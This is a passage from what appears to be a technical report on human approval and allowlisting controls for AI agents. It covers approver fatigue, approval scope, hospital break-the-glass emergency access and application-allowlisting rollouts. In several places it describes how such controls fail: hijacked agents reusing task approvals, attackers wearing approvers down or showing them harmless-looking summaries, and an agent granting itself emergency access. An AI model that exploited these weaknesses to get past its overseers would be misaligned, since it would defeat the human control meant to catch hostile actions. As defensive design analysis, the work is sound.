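Out of a million requests, the finance agent's envelope would send 90 hostile and about 15,000 legitimate ones to the second check. If these requests were like those in Fokou's test, the maximum security setting would stop roughly one more hostile request than the default and refuse about 5,400 more legitimate ones. It would be worthwhile only if the harm from one hostile request exceeded the value of 5,400 legitimate ones.

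## Asking a person to approve blocked requests

An automated check can use only the information it receives, but a person can find out more. If the finance agent asks to send 18,400 francs to an unfamiliar account, the reviewer can phone the supplier. Whether they do depends a good deal on who they are and how many requests they have already reviewed that day.

### Who to ask

The obvious person to ask is the user who gave the agent its task, since they know what the task was and can often answer within seconds. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. A user waiting for the year-end close to finish has a reason to approve the request so that the work can continue.

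The table compares the user with three alternatives. The speeds are plausible guesses for an office, not measurements.

| Approver | What they know | How fast they answer | What they have at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | What they asked for and why | Seconds if present, otherwise hours | Wants the task finished |
| A colleague in the same department | How this kind of work normally goes | Minutes to hours | Little, unless they have to sign for it |
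| The owner of the resource, such as the supplier records | What the resource is for and who may change it | Hours to a day | Has to repair the damage, and gains little from the task |
| A support desk | The company's rules, but rarely the reason for the request | As fast as its queue allows | Wants to close the ticket |

Who should approve a blocked request depends on what is in doubt. For the payment, the user can confirm that the company owes a refund, but only whoever keeps the supplier records can confirm the account number. The company could ask both people about the payment and only the user about moving invoices to a new folder. It could also let users approve some of their own requests, as Figma did for blocked programs.

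An approver may also be able to correct a request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of human review in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the agent asks the user to confirm a proposed action. In the other, a person takes control and can change the action's parameters or add missing context. The keeper of the supplier records could then fix a wrong account number instead of refusing the payment.

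### How closely people read prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. When it presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Only 0.6% of the requests outside the envelope of the finance agent in the earlier example were hostile, so even a perfect approver would approve nearly all of them. The rejected plans show that users push back when given a description they can compare with what they wanted. But people also reject a plan because they can think of a better one, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure inattention.

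Anthropic tested attention more directly, with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, and the other two numbers follow:

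| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed only the commands the classifier let through, they would have caught 6 of the 116 dangerous ones. The combined detection rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than the classifier's own. A company that has a person review commands after an automated check therefore shouldn't assume the person will catch what the check misses.

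The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, the drop partly reflects their habits rather than fatigue. Even early on, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the low detection rate.

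Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The setting was also artificial, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, though knowing that they were being evaluated might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. Without those numbers, a high detection rate is hard to judge, because refusing every command would also catch every dangerous one. The study is good evidence that people often approve plainly dangerous commands, but weaker evidence about how large the gap between people and the classifier would be in ordinary work.

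Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each one for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages would also shift if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

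*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows the same 400 reviewers over time, across 11,429 reviews of agent-written code, though it doesn't study permission prompts. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while the effort they put into comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. They might have learned that the agents' code was usually good, which would also explain the shorter comments.

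### What developers report about their own habits

Careful code reviewers aren't necessarily careful with permission prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

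Respondents who knew about the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Respondents reported their own habits, and the 64% isn't an error rate, because approving a familiar, harmless action without studying it can be sensible. The survey also had no question about allowlists, so some respondents may see only the prompts that their rules don't cover, while others see every prompt.

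Respondents who inspected line-by-line changes in code were less likely to approve four of the riskier action types without checking. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing these changes gives people something concrete to check. Ordinary permission prompts often lack such detail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effects.

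People look harder at requests they don't expect, which matters for rare requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 63.6% said they look more closely when a request is unexpected, and 67.3% said they are less likely to grant one that doesn't fit the task.

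This should help people notice an attack, but a legitimate year-end close may also look strange to someone who has never seen one. The user who ordered the close expects its closing entries, but a support desk may not. Rare work therefore needs an approver who knows why the work is being done.

### People also refuse legitimate requests

People who check requests for threats also deny some harmless ones. In a browser game by the developer Alex Wauters, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports that, across 409,000 decisions, players missed about a third of the threats. They also denied a harmless command that deletes old build files 45% of the time, and one that sets an internal source for software packages 59% of the time. Wauters picked these two examples because players so often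 got them wrong, so they don't represent harmless commands in general.

About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew it. That may be why they caught far more threats than Anthropic's testers did, and why they refused so much harmless work. But the two settings differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the frequency of threats alone.

An experiment in a calmer setting found fewer false blocks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases, and approved or blocked each of its 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. The day's tasks required the other 11 actions, and participants blocked about 6% of these. If those blocks were independent,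 about half the participants would have blocked at least one required action.

Some false blocks therefore remain when a person reviews blocked requests. The person may make fewer errors than the envelope, but can make them on the same unfamiliar work.

### How routine prompts crowd out rare ones

Every prompt takes some of the approver's time, even when the request is routine. Suppose one person answers the prompts of 20 agents like the finance agent, which together make about 2,200 requests a day. With the 98.5% coverage estimated earlier, the approver gets 33 prompts a day. If the rules also block routine supplier lookups that happen in the evening or contain slightly longer text than usual, and coverage falls to 90%, the approver gets 222 prompts a day, of which 189 are for routine work.

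| | 98.5% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per day | 33 | 222 |
| Time for each, if the approver has an hour a day | 109 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Prompts for each hostile request | About 170 | About 1,100 |

The last row assumes, as before, that 1 request in 10,000 is hostile and that 90% of hostile requests fall outside the envelope. The approver would then see a hostile request every five days in either case. The cases differ in how many harmless prompts surround it and whether the approver has time to phone anybody.

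Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the effect of such a workload. In the simulation, a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of $C$ reviews, and then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action at the $\ell$-th review is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

With a capacity of 25, the approver would catch a hostile request at a random point in the day 98% of the time with 33 prompts and 36% of the time with 222. Turan finds that sending every action to the reviewer can let through more dangerous actions than sending only some. But that result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers.

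The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which Anthropic's testers were not. If the approver instead caught 17% of hostile requests in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, better coverage would still about double the average detection rate, from 8% to 17%, but the approver would miss most hostile requests either way. The approver therefore needs better prompts as well as fewer of them. For example, "Post 212 closing entries to the 2026 ledger, reversible until 31 January" is much easier to judge than the name of a database command.

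One experiment found no benefit from fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a second group of 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They blocked only 39.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. When such actions reached them as prompts, they approved 66.8%, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action by hand. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected. But 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about somebody who faces 222.

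The decision rule from the previous section shows the value of an attentive approver. Reviewing the 18,400-franc payment with the automated check had an expected cost of 32 francs, while allowing it without review cost 110. A hurried person might spend one franc's worth of time, refuse 6% of legitimate requests and miss 86% of harmful ones, about the same share as Anthropic's testers missed. The expected cost would then be 108 francs, hardly better than no review. If a call to the supplier costs 10 francs, and the caller refuses 1% of legitimate payments and misses 5% of harmful ones, the expected cost falls to about 18 francs. These last error rates are invented, but a company could afford a fairly expensive check if it needed one only a few times a week.

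Attackers can also exploit a tired approver. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind anticipating attacks that wear approvers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. If an envelope sends little routine work to a person, a sudden run of approval requests is unusual, so attempts to wear the approver down are easier to spot.

### What an approval should cover

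An approval can cover a single request, a whole task, a fixed period or all future requests of the same type. Suppose the year-end close needs 200 requests of 25 types, none of them in the envelope.

| The approval covers | Prompts during the close | What the agent can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 200 | Nothing new |
| One task | 1 | Nothing new once the close has ended |
| A fixed time, such as until 31 January | 25, one per type | Requests of those types until then, for any task |
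| A permanent rule | 25, one per type | Requests of those types at any time |

Approving each request separately leaves the envelope unchanged, so one careless approval does limited harm. But the approver has to answer the same sort of question 200 times and is unlikely to read the last one as carefully as the first.

People can judge a whole task better than a single request. The user can read a short plan for the close and see whether it includes anything unexpected, such as a payment. After approval, the system has to recognise which requests belong to the close and when the close has ended. If it can't, an attacker who hijacks the agent halfway through can use the approval too. Stating the limits clearly, as Yang and colleagues did in their test requests, would help an automated check enforce them.

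Time limits are simpler to enforce, because the permission expires without anyone deciding that the task is finished. They work poorly when nobody knows how long the task will take. If the permission expires on 31 January and the close runs late, the agent stops with the books half closed. A longer limit avoids this, but every other task can use the permission until it expires.

A permanent rule adds the request type to the envelope. That saves 25 prompts next January, but it would also let a hijacked agent post closing entries in July. If the close takes five days, the agent doesn't need the permission for the other 360 days of the year. A permanent rule makes more sense for supplier lookups, which the agent needs every day and which do little harm.

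Many people give a permanent answer just to stop the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. People give permanent answers much less often when they set rules in advance rather than in the middle of a task. In the simulated-day experiment, participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10.

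The two findings suggest that the prompt shouldn't include a button for making a permission permanent. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A company could limit the prompt to approving the request or the task, and have the resource's owner decide on permanent rules later, using the request's history.

A refusal also needs a scope. Salerno and colleagues recommend that users be able to distinguish rejecting one action from ruling out an entire approach. If the approver refuses a payment because the account number looks wrong, the agent should look for the right one. If the approver refuses because the company doesn't owe the refund, the agent shouldn't try another account or payment method. The agent can't distinguish these cases unless somebody tells it which one applies.

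### Emergency access

Some requests can't wait for an approver. If the accounts database fails at two in the morning, the engineer on duty may need the agent to restore a backup immediately, even though the restore tool is outside the agent's envelope and the tool's owner is asleep. Emergency access lets the engineer grant the permission alone, but the engineer must state a reason and answer for the decision in a later audit.

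Hospitals have used this arrangement, which they often call "breaking the glass", for decades. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains that they need it because care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, and because in a crisis letting a clinician see the record matters more than keeping it private. A later audit is supposed to deter people from opening records out of curiosity.

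An audit can't undo an action, so it works best when the action is reversible or when the prospect of discovery deters misuse. Restoring a backup is a reasonable candidate for emergency access if the company first saves the current data, but the 18,400-franc payment is a poor one. The person who uses emergency access must also be identifiable and accountable. An agent that could grant itself this access would have no limits beyond its own judgement, and a hijacked agent could use it to get around the envelope.

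### When the exception becomes the normal route

The audit works only if somebody can do it. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records and concluded that staff used the exception mechanism too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and so many of the stated reasons were standard phrases or uninformative, that auditing it for misuse was not feasible.

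A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives figures for what appears to be the same Norwegian study. Staff had used self-authorisation to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had done so. Even if an auditor checked only one such access per record, at five minutes each, the 50,000 checks would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

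Auditing a sample doesn't solve the problem when misuse is rare. Suppose staff misuse the exception 20 times. If it is used 200 times in total, an auditor who checks 200 uses finds every case. If it is used 50,000 times, a random sample of 200 has a 92% chance of containing no misuse. Improper uses are hard to find among many legitimate ones, just as a dangerous request is hard to notice among routine prompts.

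Measurements from a Portuguese hospital show how an exception can become the main route even when staff get a warning each time. Portuguese law restricts genetic reports to a defined group of specialists. Until April 2009, other staff at the São João hospital in Porto could open the reports in its electronic record system anyway. From May 2009, the system warned them of the law and the possible consequences, and asked for a reason before it let them in. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*, compared the two periods:

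| | Before the warning (18 months) | With the warning (44 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports opened by authorised staff | 159 | 567 |
| Reports opened by other staff | 842 | 3,071 |
| Other staff's share of reports opened | 84% | 84% |
| Attempts abandoned at the warning | No warning | 2,537 |

The warning had some effect, since staff outside the authorised group gave up 45% of their attempts. Some may have been curious, and others may have needed the report and been put off, in which case the warning caused false blocks. The log doesn't show which attempts were which. But these staff still accounted for the same share of opened reports as before.

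The reasons they gave suggest that the list of authorised staff was wrong. In 525 cases, the person wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. In another 834, they chose the ready-made answer that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. These look like ordinary requests that the rules didn't cover, so staff had to use a procedure meant for emergencies.

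However, the stated reasons did little to help find misuse. The most common, given for 40% of these accesses, was the ready-made answer that the report was urgent. One of the three heaviest users gave this answer 134 times, and another claimed 131 times to belong to the authorised group. The hospital had only about 70 such accesses a month, few enough to check, but an auditor would still have had to find out what was urgent in each case.

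Norwegian hospitals have tried to reduce the need for exceptions by tying access to treatment decisions. According to the Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14*, a decision to treat the patient must exist before staff may open the record, so access depends on their involvement with the patient as well as their job title. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, surveyed users and administrators of such a system and found that staff still needed to use exceptions extensively to keep patients safe, because the rules didn't follow the way treatment moved between departments. Nobody systematically followed up the long logs that resulted. An earlier simulation, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, had found that checking even a few percent of the entries would be a very large job at a large hospital with role-based access.

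A low number of overrides doesn't guarantee a working audit either. In Australia's national system of health records, emergency access overrides the limits that patients have set. The country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, states in *My Health Record emergency access function* that staff should rarely need it and that unauthorised use can bring civil or criminal penalties. Government News reports that monthly use rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and that only 8.2% of cases matched the intended purpose. The country's audit office, the ANAO, found that the agency in charge couldn't assure itself that every use had respected patients' privacy, although 205 cases a month was few enough for the agency to ask about each one.

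Hospitals can also make the exception routine by design. Henry (2025) notes in *Myth or fact?* that some US health organisations require staff to break the glass for every patient, although the feature can be limited to records that need special protection, such as those of co-workers. A clinician who has to do this dozens of times a day will presumably click through without much thought.

For an agent, the company can decide in advance how many emergency accesses it can audit. If somebody has time to check ten a week, including a call to the person who used each one, 40 in a week means that either an unusual emergency has occurred or the envelope lacks something the work regularly needs. The auditor can tell which from the stated reasons, if people write them in their own words. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in their hospital's log were good starting points for working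 out how staff could get the same access without an exception.

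## Moving from monitoring to blocking: evidence from application allowlisting

In monitoring mode, a system records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. A company that has tested its envelope this way still has to decide when to start blocking, and for which agents. Administrators of office computers have faced the same decision for years with application allowlisting, also called application control, which lets a computer run only approved programs.

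### How an allowlist recognises a program

Each time a program tries to start, the allowlisting software checks whether a rule covers it. Sedgewick and colleagues describe rules that identify a program by its folder, its publisher's digital signature, its reputation or its exact contents. CISA's *Application Whitelisting (AWL)*, a planning guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds rules about behaviour, such as whether a program may start other programs. The way a rule identifies a program determines what happens when the publisher updates it.

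| Rule based on | What it allows | After an update | Legitimate programs it may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Everything in an approved folder | The program runs if it stays in that folder | Programs installed elsewhere |
| Signature | Everything from an approved publisher | The program runs unless the publisher has changed its signing key | Unsigned programs |
| Reputation | Programs that a service knows to be good | The program runs once the service knows the new version | Programs that few people use |
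| Behaviour | Approved sequences of actions | The program runs unless it now acts differently | Programs doing an unusual job |
| Hash | One exact version of a file | The program stops until someone adds the new version | Every version not yet on the list |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different code. Hash rules are therefore precise but need constant maintenance. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that the allowlist may block patched software in organisations that install security patches quickly. They suggest rejecting an allowlisting product if administrators have to switch it off to install security updates.

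Broader rules cause fewer of these interruptions but allow more unsafe software. A path rule allows any malware that an attacker can copy into the approved folder, so it is safe only if ordinary users can't write there. A signature rule allows everything the publisher has signed, including old versions with known security holes.

Smart App Control, an allowlisting feature of Windows 11, can treat a legitimate, signed program as unsigned. According to text/plain's *Smart App Control* (2026), a blog post by a member of the Microsoft Defender team, the feature doesn't recognise certificates that a company has issued to itself, even if the company's computers otherwise trust them. Early versions couldn't read signatures made with elliptic-curve cryptography. The feature also checks every component that a program loads, so one unsigned plug-in can stop part of an application from working.

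CISA recommends starting with whichever methods are easy and working towards hashes, which protect against the most advanced attackers. It expects hash and behaviour rules to cause more false blocks if they come straight from recorded use than if staff have refined them first. It gives no percentages, but expects a "low" rate after refinement. New programs will still need new rules.

### How many legitimate programs are rare

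Allowlisting is hard because many legitimate programs are rare. In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, Li, Roundy and colleagues studied program files on the computers of Norton users who had agreed to share data. About 89% of the files reported in 2015 existed on only one computer, up from 81% in 2012. The share was 94% when files first appeared, which is when security software has to judge them, before anyone knows whether they will spread.

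Files found on only one computer were mostly harmless, with 80 benign files for every malicious one. Rarity alone was also almost no help in identifying malware, because 86% of known malware files in 2015 were on a single computer, about the same share as for files in general.

Many of the rare files were variants of common software. The largest source was Microsoft's .NET framework, which can translate a program on each user's computer into machine code suited to that computer. The resulting file often has a hash that exists nowhere else. Some publishers put a serial number or licence key into each customer's copy, which has the same effect. Tools for building websites can generate thousands of program files on one machine. A hash rule treats all of these files as unknown programs.

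The 89% is a share of files, not of program launches. A web browser counts as one file no matter how often people open it, so an allowlist of common programs would block far fewer than 89% of launches. The rare files were concentrated on certain computers. Almost 40% of machines had few or none, and more than 94% had fewer than 100. Li and colleagues compared 10 million computers that had at least ten benign single-computer files with 10 million that had no single-computer files. One component of Visual Studio, a set of tools for writing software, was 8,511 times as common in the first group.

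Li and colleagues also built a classifier that examines the file itself instead of its popularity. It detected 92% of malicious files that appeared on only one computer and wrongly flagged 1.4% of benign ones. There are 80 such benign files for each malicious one, so if that error rate applied to all of them, slightly more than half of the flagged files would be harmless. They reduce this problem by first removing obviously benign files, such as those that known development tools produce.

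Many files remain unclassified even after years of waiting for more information. In *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*, Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci examined 1.8 million files that users of 1.1 million computers downloaded and ran over seven months in 2014. Almost 90% of the files appeared on only one computer each. Two years later, the researchers still couldn't classify 83% of the files as benign or malicious, even with a commercial list of safe files and the verdicts of more than 50 antivirus programs. At least one of these unclassified files had run on 69% of the computers. An allowlist that required a known good reputation would have interrupted the users of all those computers at least once, though some of the interruptions would presumably have stopped malware.

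The data make the tail look somewhat longer than it was, because the monitoring software didn't report popular files or updates from major publishers such as Microsoft. The figures are also more than ten years old, but the causes Li and colleagues give for rare files, such as licence keys and locally compiled programs, don't depend on the year.

Signatures were a poor guide to safety in this sample. About 66% of the malicious files had a valid signature, compared with 31% of the benign ones, so a rule that allowed signed files and blocked unsigned ones would have allowed most of the malware and blocked most of the benign files. Much of the malware was adware or came in misleading installers, whose makers had good reason to appear legitimate. A list of trusted publishers would work better, but of the 1,870 publishers that had signed malicious files, 513 had also signed benign ones.

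Rahbarinia and colleagues had more success with rules that combine several attributes, such as the file's signer and the program that downloaded it. With a target of at most 0.1% false alarms, these rules more than doubled the number of files the researchers could classify. Similarly, Sanders and Yue found that rules based on attributes covered more later work in cloud logs than a list of past permissions did.

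A personal allowlist doesn't depend on how well known a program is. The Windows system CodeShield aims to block all foreign code that the user didn't ask for, and relies on the user to make the decisions that matter to security. In 2012, Gates, Li and colleagues had 38 people run it on their own laptops for six weeks and concluded that the design was usable. That is encouraging for everyday programs, but if someone needs a program on only one day a year, a six-week trial has only about a 12% chance of including that day.

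### Five stages between recording and blocking

Since some false blocks are inevitable, CISA recommends tightening an allowlist in five stages. The last column of the table below applies each stage to the finance agent's rare refund in a foreign currency.

| Stage | What happens to an unknown program | What would happen to the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Train | It runs, and staff use the record to write the first rules | The agent pays it, and the log records the payment |
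| Alert and refine | It runs, and IT staff receive an alert | The agent pays it, and someone checks whether the rules should cover it |
| User bypass | It stops until the user confirms it, and IT staff receive an alert | The user confirms the payment |
| Support-desk bypass | It stops until the support desk enables it | The user has to contact the support desk |
| Block | It stops, and the user can only appeal | The payment waits for the outcome of an appeal |

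An organisation decides how long each stage lasts, and different departments can be at different stages. The two bypass stages are the most useful for rare work. They interrupt people, so everyone learns what the rules will do, but a legitimate task can still go ahead. They also show how an agent reacts when it is blocked, which a monitoring log can't show.

The timing of the stages matters more than their order. If the company trains its envelope in April and reaches full blocking in September, the year-end close in January will run under full blocking without having first run under a less strict stage. The company could keep the finance agent in user bypass until it has completed one year-end close, even if its other agents move on sooner.

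Staying in the early stages also lets through hostile requests that the envelope would have stopped. The 20 finance agents from the previous section make about 2,200 requests a day. In a month, an envelope with 98.5% coverage would block about 990 of their legitimate requests and about six hostile ones. Immediate blocking without any bypass would therefore be worthwhile only if the average hostile request did at least about 165 times as much harm as the average false block.

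That ratio will differ between types of request, and the company can treat each type differently. Sedgewick and colleagues note that many allowlisting products can enforce some rules while only monitoring others. For example, a product might block changes to operating system files but only record changes to settings. The company could similarly require a person to confirm unfamiliar payments from the first day, but only record unfamiliar supplier lookups for several months.

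Anything that runs during the training stage may end up on the list. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend building the list from a freshly installed computer that no one has used, because a scan of a used computer might approve malware already on it. An agent has no equivalent of a fresh computer, and the nearest thing is a set of rehearsed tasks, which will leave out any the company forgets.

### Why many rollouts stall

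In CISA's judgement, there appear to be "fewer successful AWL implementations than horror stories or failed attempts". This is an impression from reviewing organisations' experience, not a count, and failures may be more memorable than successes. But the guide explains the failures in some detail.

Staffing is the main obstacle to getting an allowlist past its first deployment. An allowlist needs people permanently assigned to run it, and others to analyse alerts and refine the rules. It also needs occasional help from experts on the organisation's most important systems, who are usually busy. Using software the organisation already owns saves money but requires more skilled people to configure it. CISA warns that an organisation without enough staff never gets past the first deployment, which usually gives minimal protection against outside attackers.

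An organisation also needs a policy on which software people may use. Without one, an analyst who sees an alert about an unknown program can't tell whether to approve it. Managers have to support the restrictions, and users need to believe that somebody will listen when the allowlist stops their work. According to the guide, many people declare allowlisting a failure before it has begun.

Most of the successful allowlisting deployments that CISA knows of came during a major technology upgrade or after a serious security breach, when staff were already rebuilding computers and testing software. A company could likewise introduce an envelope when it moves its agents to a new model, because it has to test them then and the old model's log may no longer be a good guide to their behavior.

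According to a 2017 mailing-list post, Colby College had licences to run an allowlisting product on 300 computers but had got it working on only about 70, and its security director was looking for something else. Replying on the same list, Grilli (2017), in *Endpoint Protection*, described a smoother start at Penn State. Grilli had spent a few weeks in monitoring mode on fewer than 100 staff computers and found that the rules would have blocked few legitimate programs. Conditions were favourable because all the computers had the same standard software and staff couldn't install anything. Grilli still expected more problems and said the university might abandon the project if it became too much to manage.

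The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, reports survey responses from 180 federal bodies in *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025). ASD rates each body's application control on a scale from 0 to 3. Level 2 has been mandatory for much of the government since July 2022.

| Financial year | Federal bodies at level 2 or higher for application control |
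|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57% |
| 2023–24 | 36% |
| 2024–25 | 48% |

The fall in 2023–24 came after ASD tightened level 2 in November 2023 to include a yearly review of the rules and a list, recommended by Microsoft, of programs to block. Many bodies that had an allowlist evidently weren't doing these things, so the fall doesn't mean that a fifth of the government switched its allowlists off. Two years later, about half the bodies were still below level 2, though application control was not unusual in this respect. Only 22% of the bodies had reached level 2 on all eight security measures that ASD rates.

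These bodies assessed themselves, and they could count an alternative safeguard if it gave equivalent protection. The survey is good evidence that many organisations find allowlisting hard to do fully even when it is compulsory. But it measures whether controls are in place, not how much legitimate work they block, so we can't tell from it how often false blocks are the reason.

### Letting employees approve programs

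Google tried to solve the staffing problem by sharing the work among its employees. Its Macs ran Santa, an allowlisting tool that Figma has also used. Santa's lockdown mode allows only approved programs to run. Suh and Saltonstall (2021) explain in *Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection* that a central team couldn't have approved all the software Google's employees wanted. So the company built Upvote, where employees vote on blocked programs.

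When Santa blocks an unknown program, Upvote shows the user an analysis from VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. The user can then vote to allow the program. Once the votes reach a first threshold, only the people who voted can run it, so a mistaken approval exposes only a few computers at first. At a second, much higher threshold, everyone can run it. If one user flags the program as malware, voting stops until an administrator reviews it.

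Administrators can also approve a publisher's certificate, which lets that publisher's programs run without a vote. An application may consist of many program files, and Mac users can vote on all of them at once. This spares them a long series of prompts, just as approving an agent's whole task would spare users from approving each request.

Voting works worst for rare programs. If only one employee needs a program, it may never get a second vote unless a colleague votes for something they don't need. North Pole Security's *Approval Workflows* describes the current commercial version, in which the first threshold must be at least two votes. The company therefore also lets users approve a program for their own computers, or ask a manager or a named approver. In each case, the administrator can require an automated risk check first, and an approver can demand a written reason. Self-approval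 suits rare programs best because it needs no second person, and the new rule applies only to the requester's computers.

People who write software need more than this, since every new build of a program has a new hash. Suh and Saltonstall describe two remedies. Employees can ask to leave lockdown mode, and if Google grants the request, their computers block only programs known to be bad. Alternatively, an administrator can mark a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, as trusted. All programs it produces can then run on the computer where they were built. In the version North Pole Security sells, this approval lasts six months.

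North Pole Security's *Social voting* claims that Google used the method for over a decade on more than 100,000 Macs "without blocking legitimate work". The quoted claim can't be literally true, because users vote only after Santa has blocked something, and Google needed exemptions for some users. A fairer claim would be that most blocks were short. Suh and Saltonstall say that users could run a program within seconds of voting on it, though presumably only once it had enough votes.

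Praetorian, a security company, rolled out the same two tools. According to its *Implementing Application Whitelisting with Google Santa and Upvote (Part 1 of 2)*, users in the first small trial might have to get 20 or 30 programs approved. As more people joined, this fell to fewer than five, and many non-technical employees saw no prompts at all, probably because the first users had already approved the common programs. A company that introduces an envelope one department at a time should expect the first department to handle most of the approvals, and shouldn't judge the whole deployment by that department's complaints.

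The company lost some productivity in the first couple of days and needed management to accept the loss. It also worried that employees would move their work to personal devices to avoid the prompts. But the prompts also helped people notice that they had installed many programs they no longer used. When they needed a tool only once, they began to run it in a temporary virtual machine (a simulated computer they could delete afterwards) instead of asking for permanent approval. Agents could likewise do some of their rare work in a sandbox instead of getting permanent permission for it.

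There were few prompts partly because Santa checks programs but not scripts. Anyone can run a Python or Bash script through an interpreter that is already on the allowlist, so some of the work that might have caused false blocks was never checked. Praetorian acknowledges that an attacker who persuades a user to run such a script could take control of the computer.

### Leaving out the computers that don't fit

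Microsoft's Smart App Control checks whether its rules suit the user's work rather than adapting them to the user. It starts in an evaluation mode, in which it watches which programs the person installs and uses but doesn't block any. Windows then turns the feature on if it would rarely get in the way, or off if it would regularly interrupt legitimate work. Microsoft says the feature may be turned off for developers and corporate users. The reason is that they often run unsigned code or code that few other people use.

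This keeps false blocks low among the people who have the feature, but partly by excluding those who would have had the most. A company that enforced an envelope only on agents that rarely stepped outside it during monitoring would likewise see few false blocks, and might conclude that the rules were good. It would leave out the general-purpose agents with varied work, which often have the broadest permissions and read the most untrusted text. The company should report how many agents it left out alongside the false-block rate for the rest.

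Evaluation also has to last long enough to include rare legitimate activity. A home user who installs tax software once a year could look like an ideal candidate for blocking if evaluated only in June. The effect of a block then depends on how easily the user can get around it. For certain types of files from the internet, such as shortcuts and disk images, Smart App Control shows a message with no option to continue. The user has to remove the mark that identifies the file as a download or temporarily turn off the whole feature.

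Until April 2026, users who turned the feature off could get it back only by resetting or reinstalling Windows. Someone who turned it off to run one important program that it wrongly blocked could therefore lose the protection for good. Current versions of Windows 11 let users turn it back on. Santa's commercial version similarly lets developers return to monitoring mode temporarily. For an agent, a temporary exception should end automatically. Otherwise, an exception made for one difficult year-end close could leave the envelope switched off until somebody notices.

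### Where agents differ from programs

Much of this experience should apply to agents, especially the value of bypass stages and the need for staff. The rules themselves are harder to transfer because agents' requests are less stable than programs.

| | Program | Agent request |
|---|---|---|
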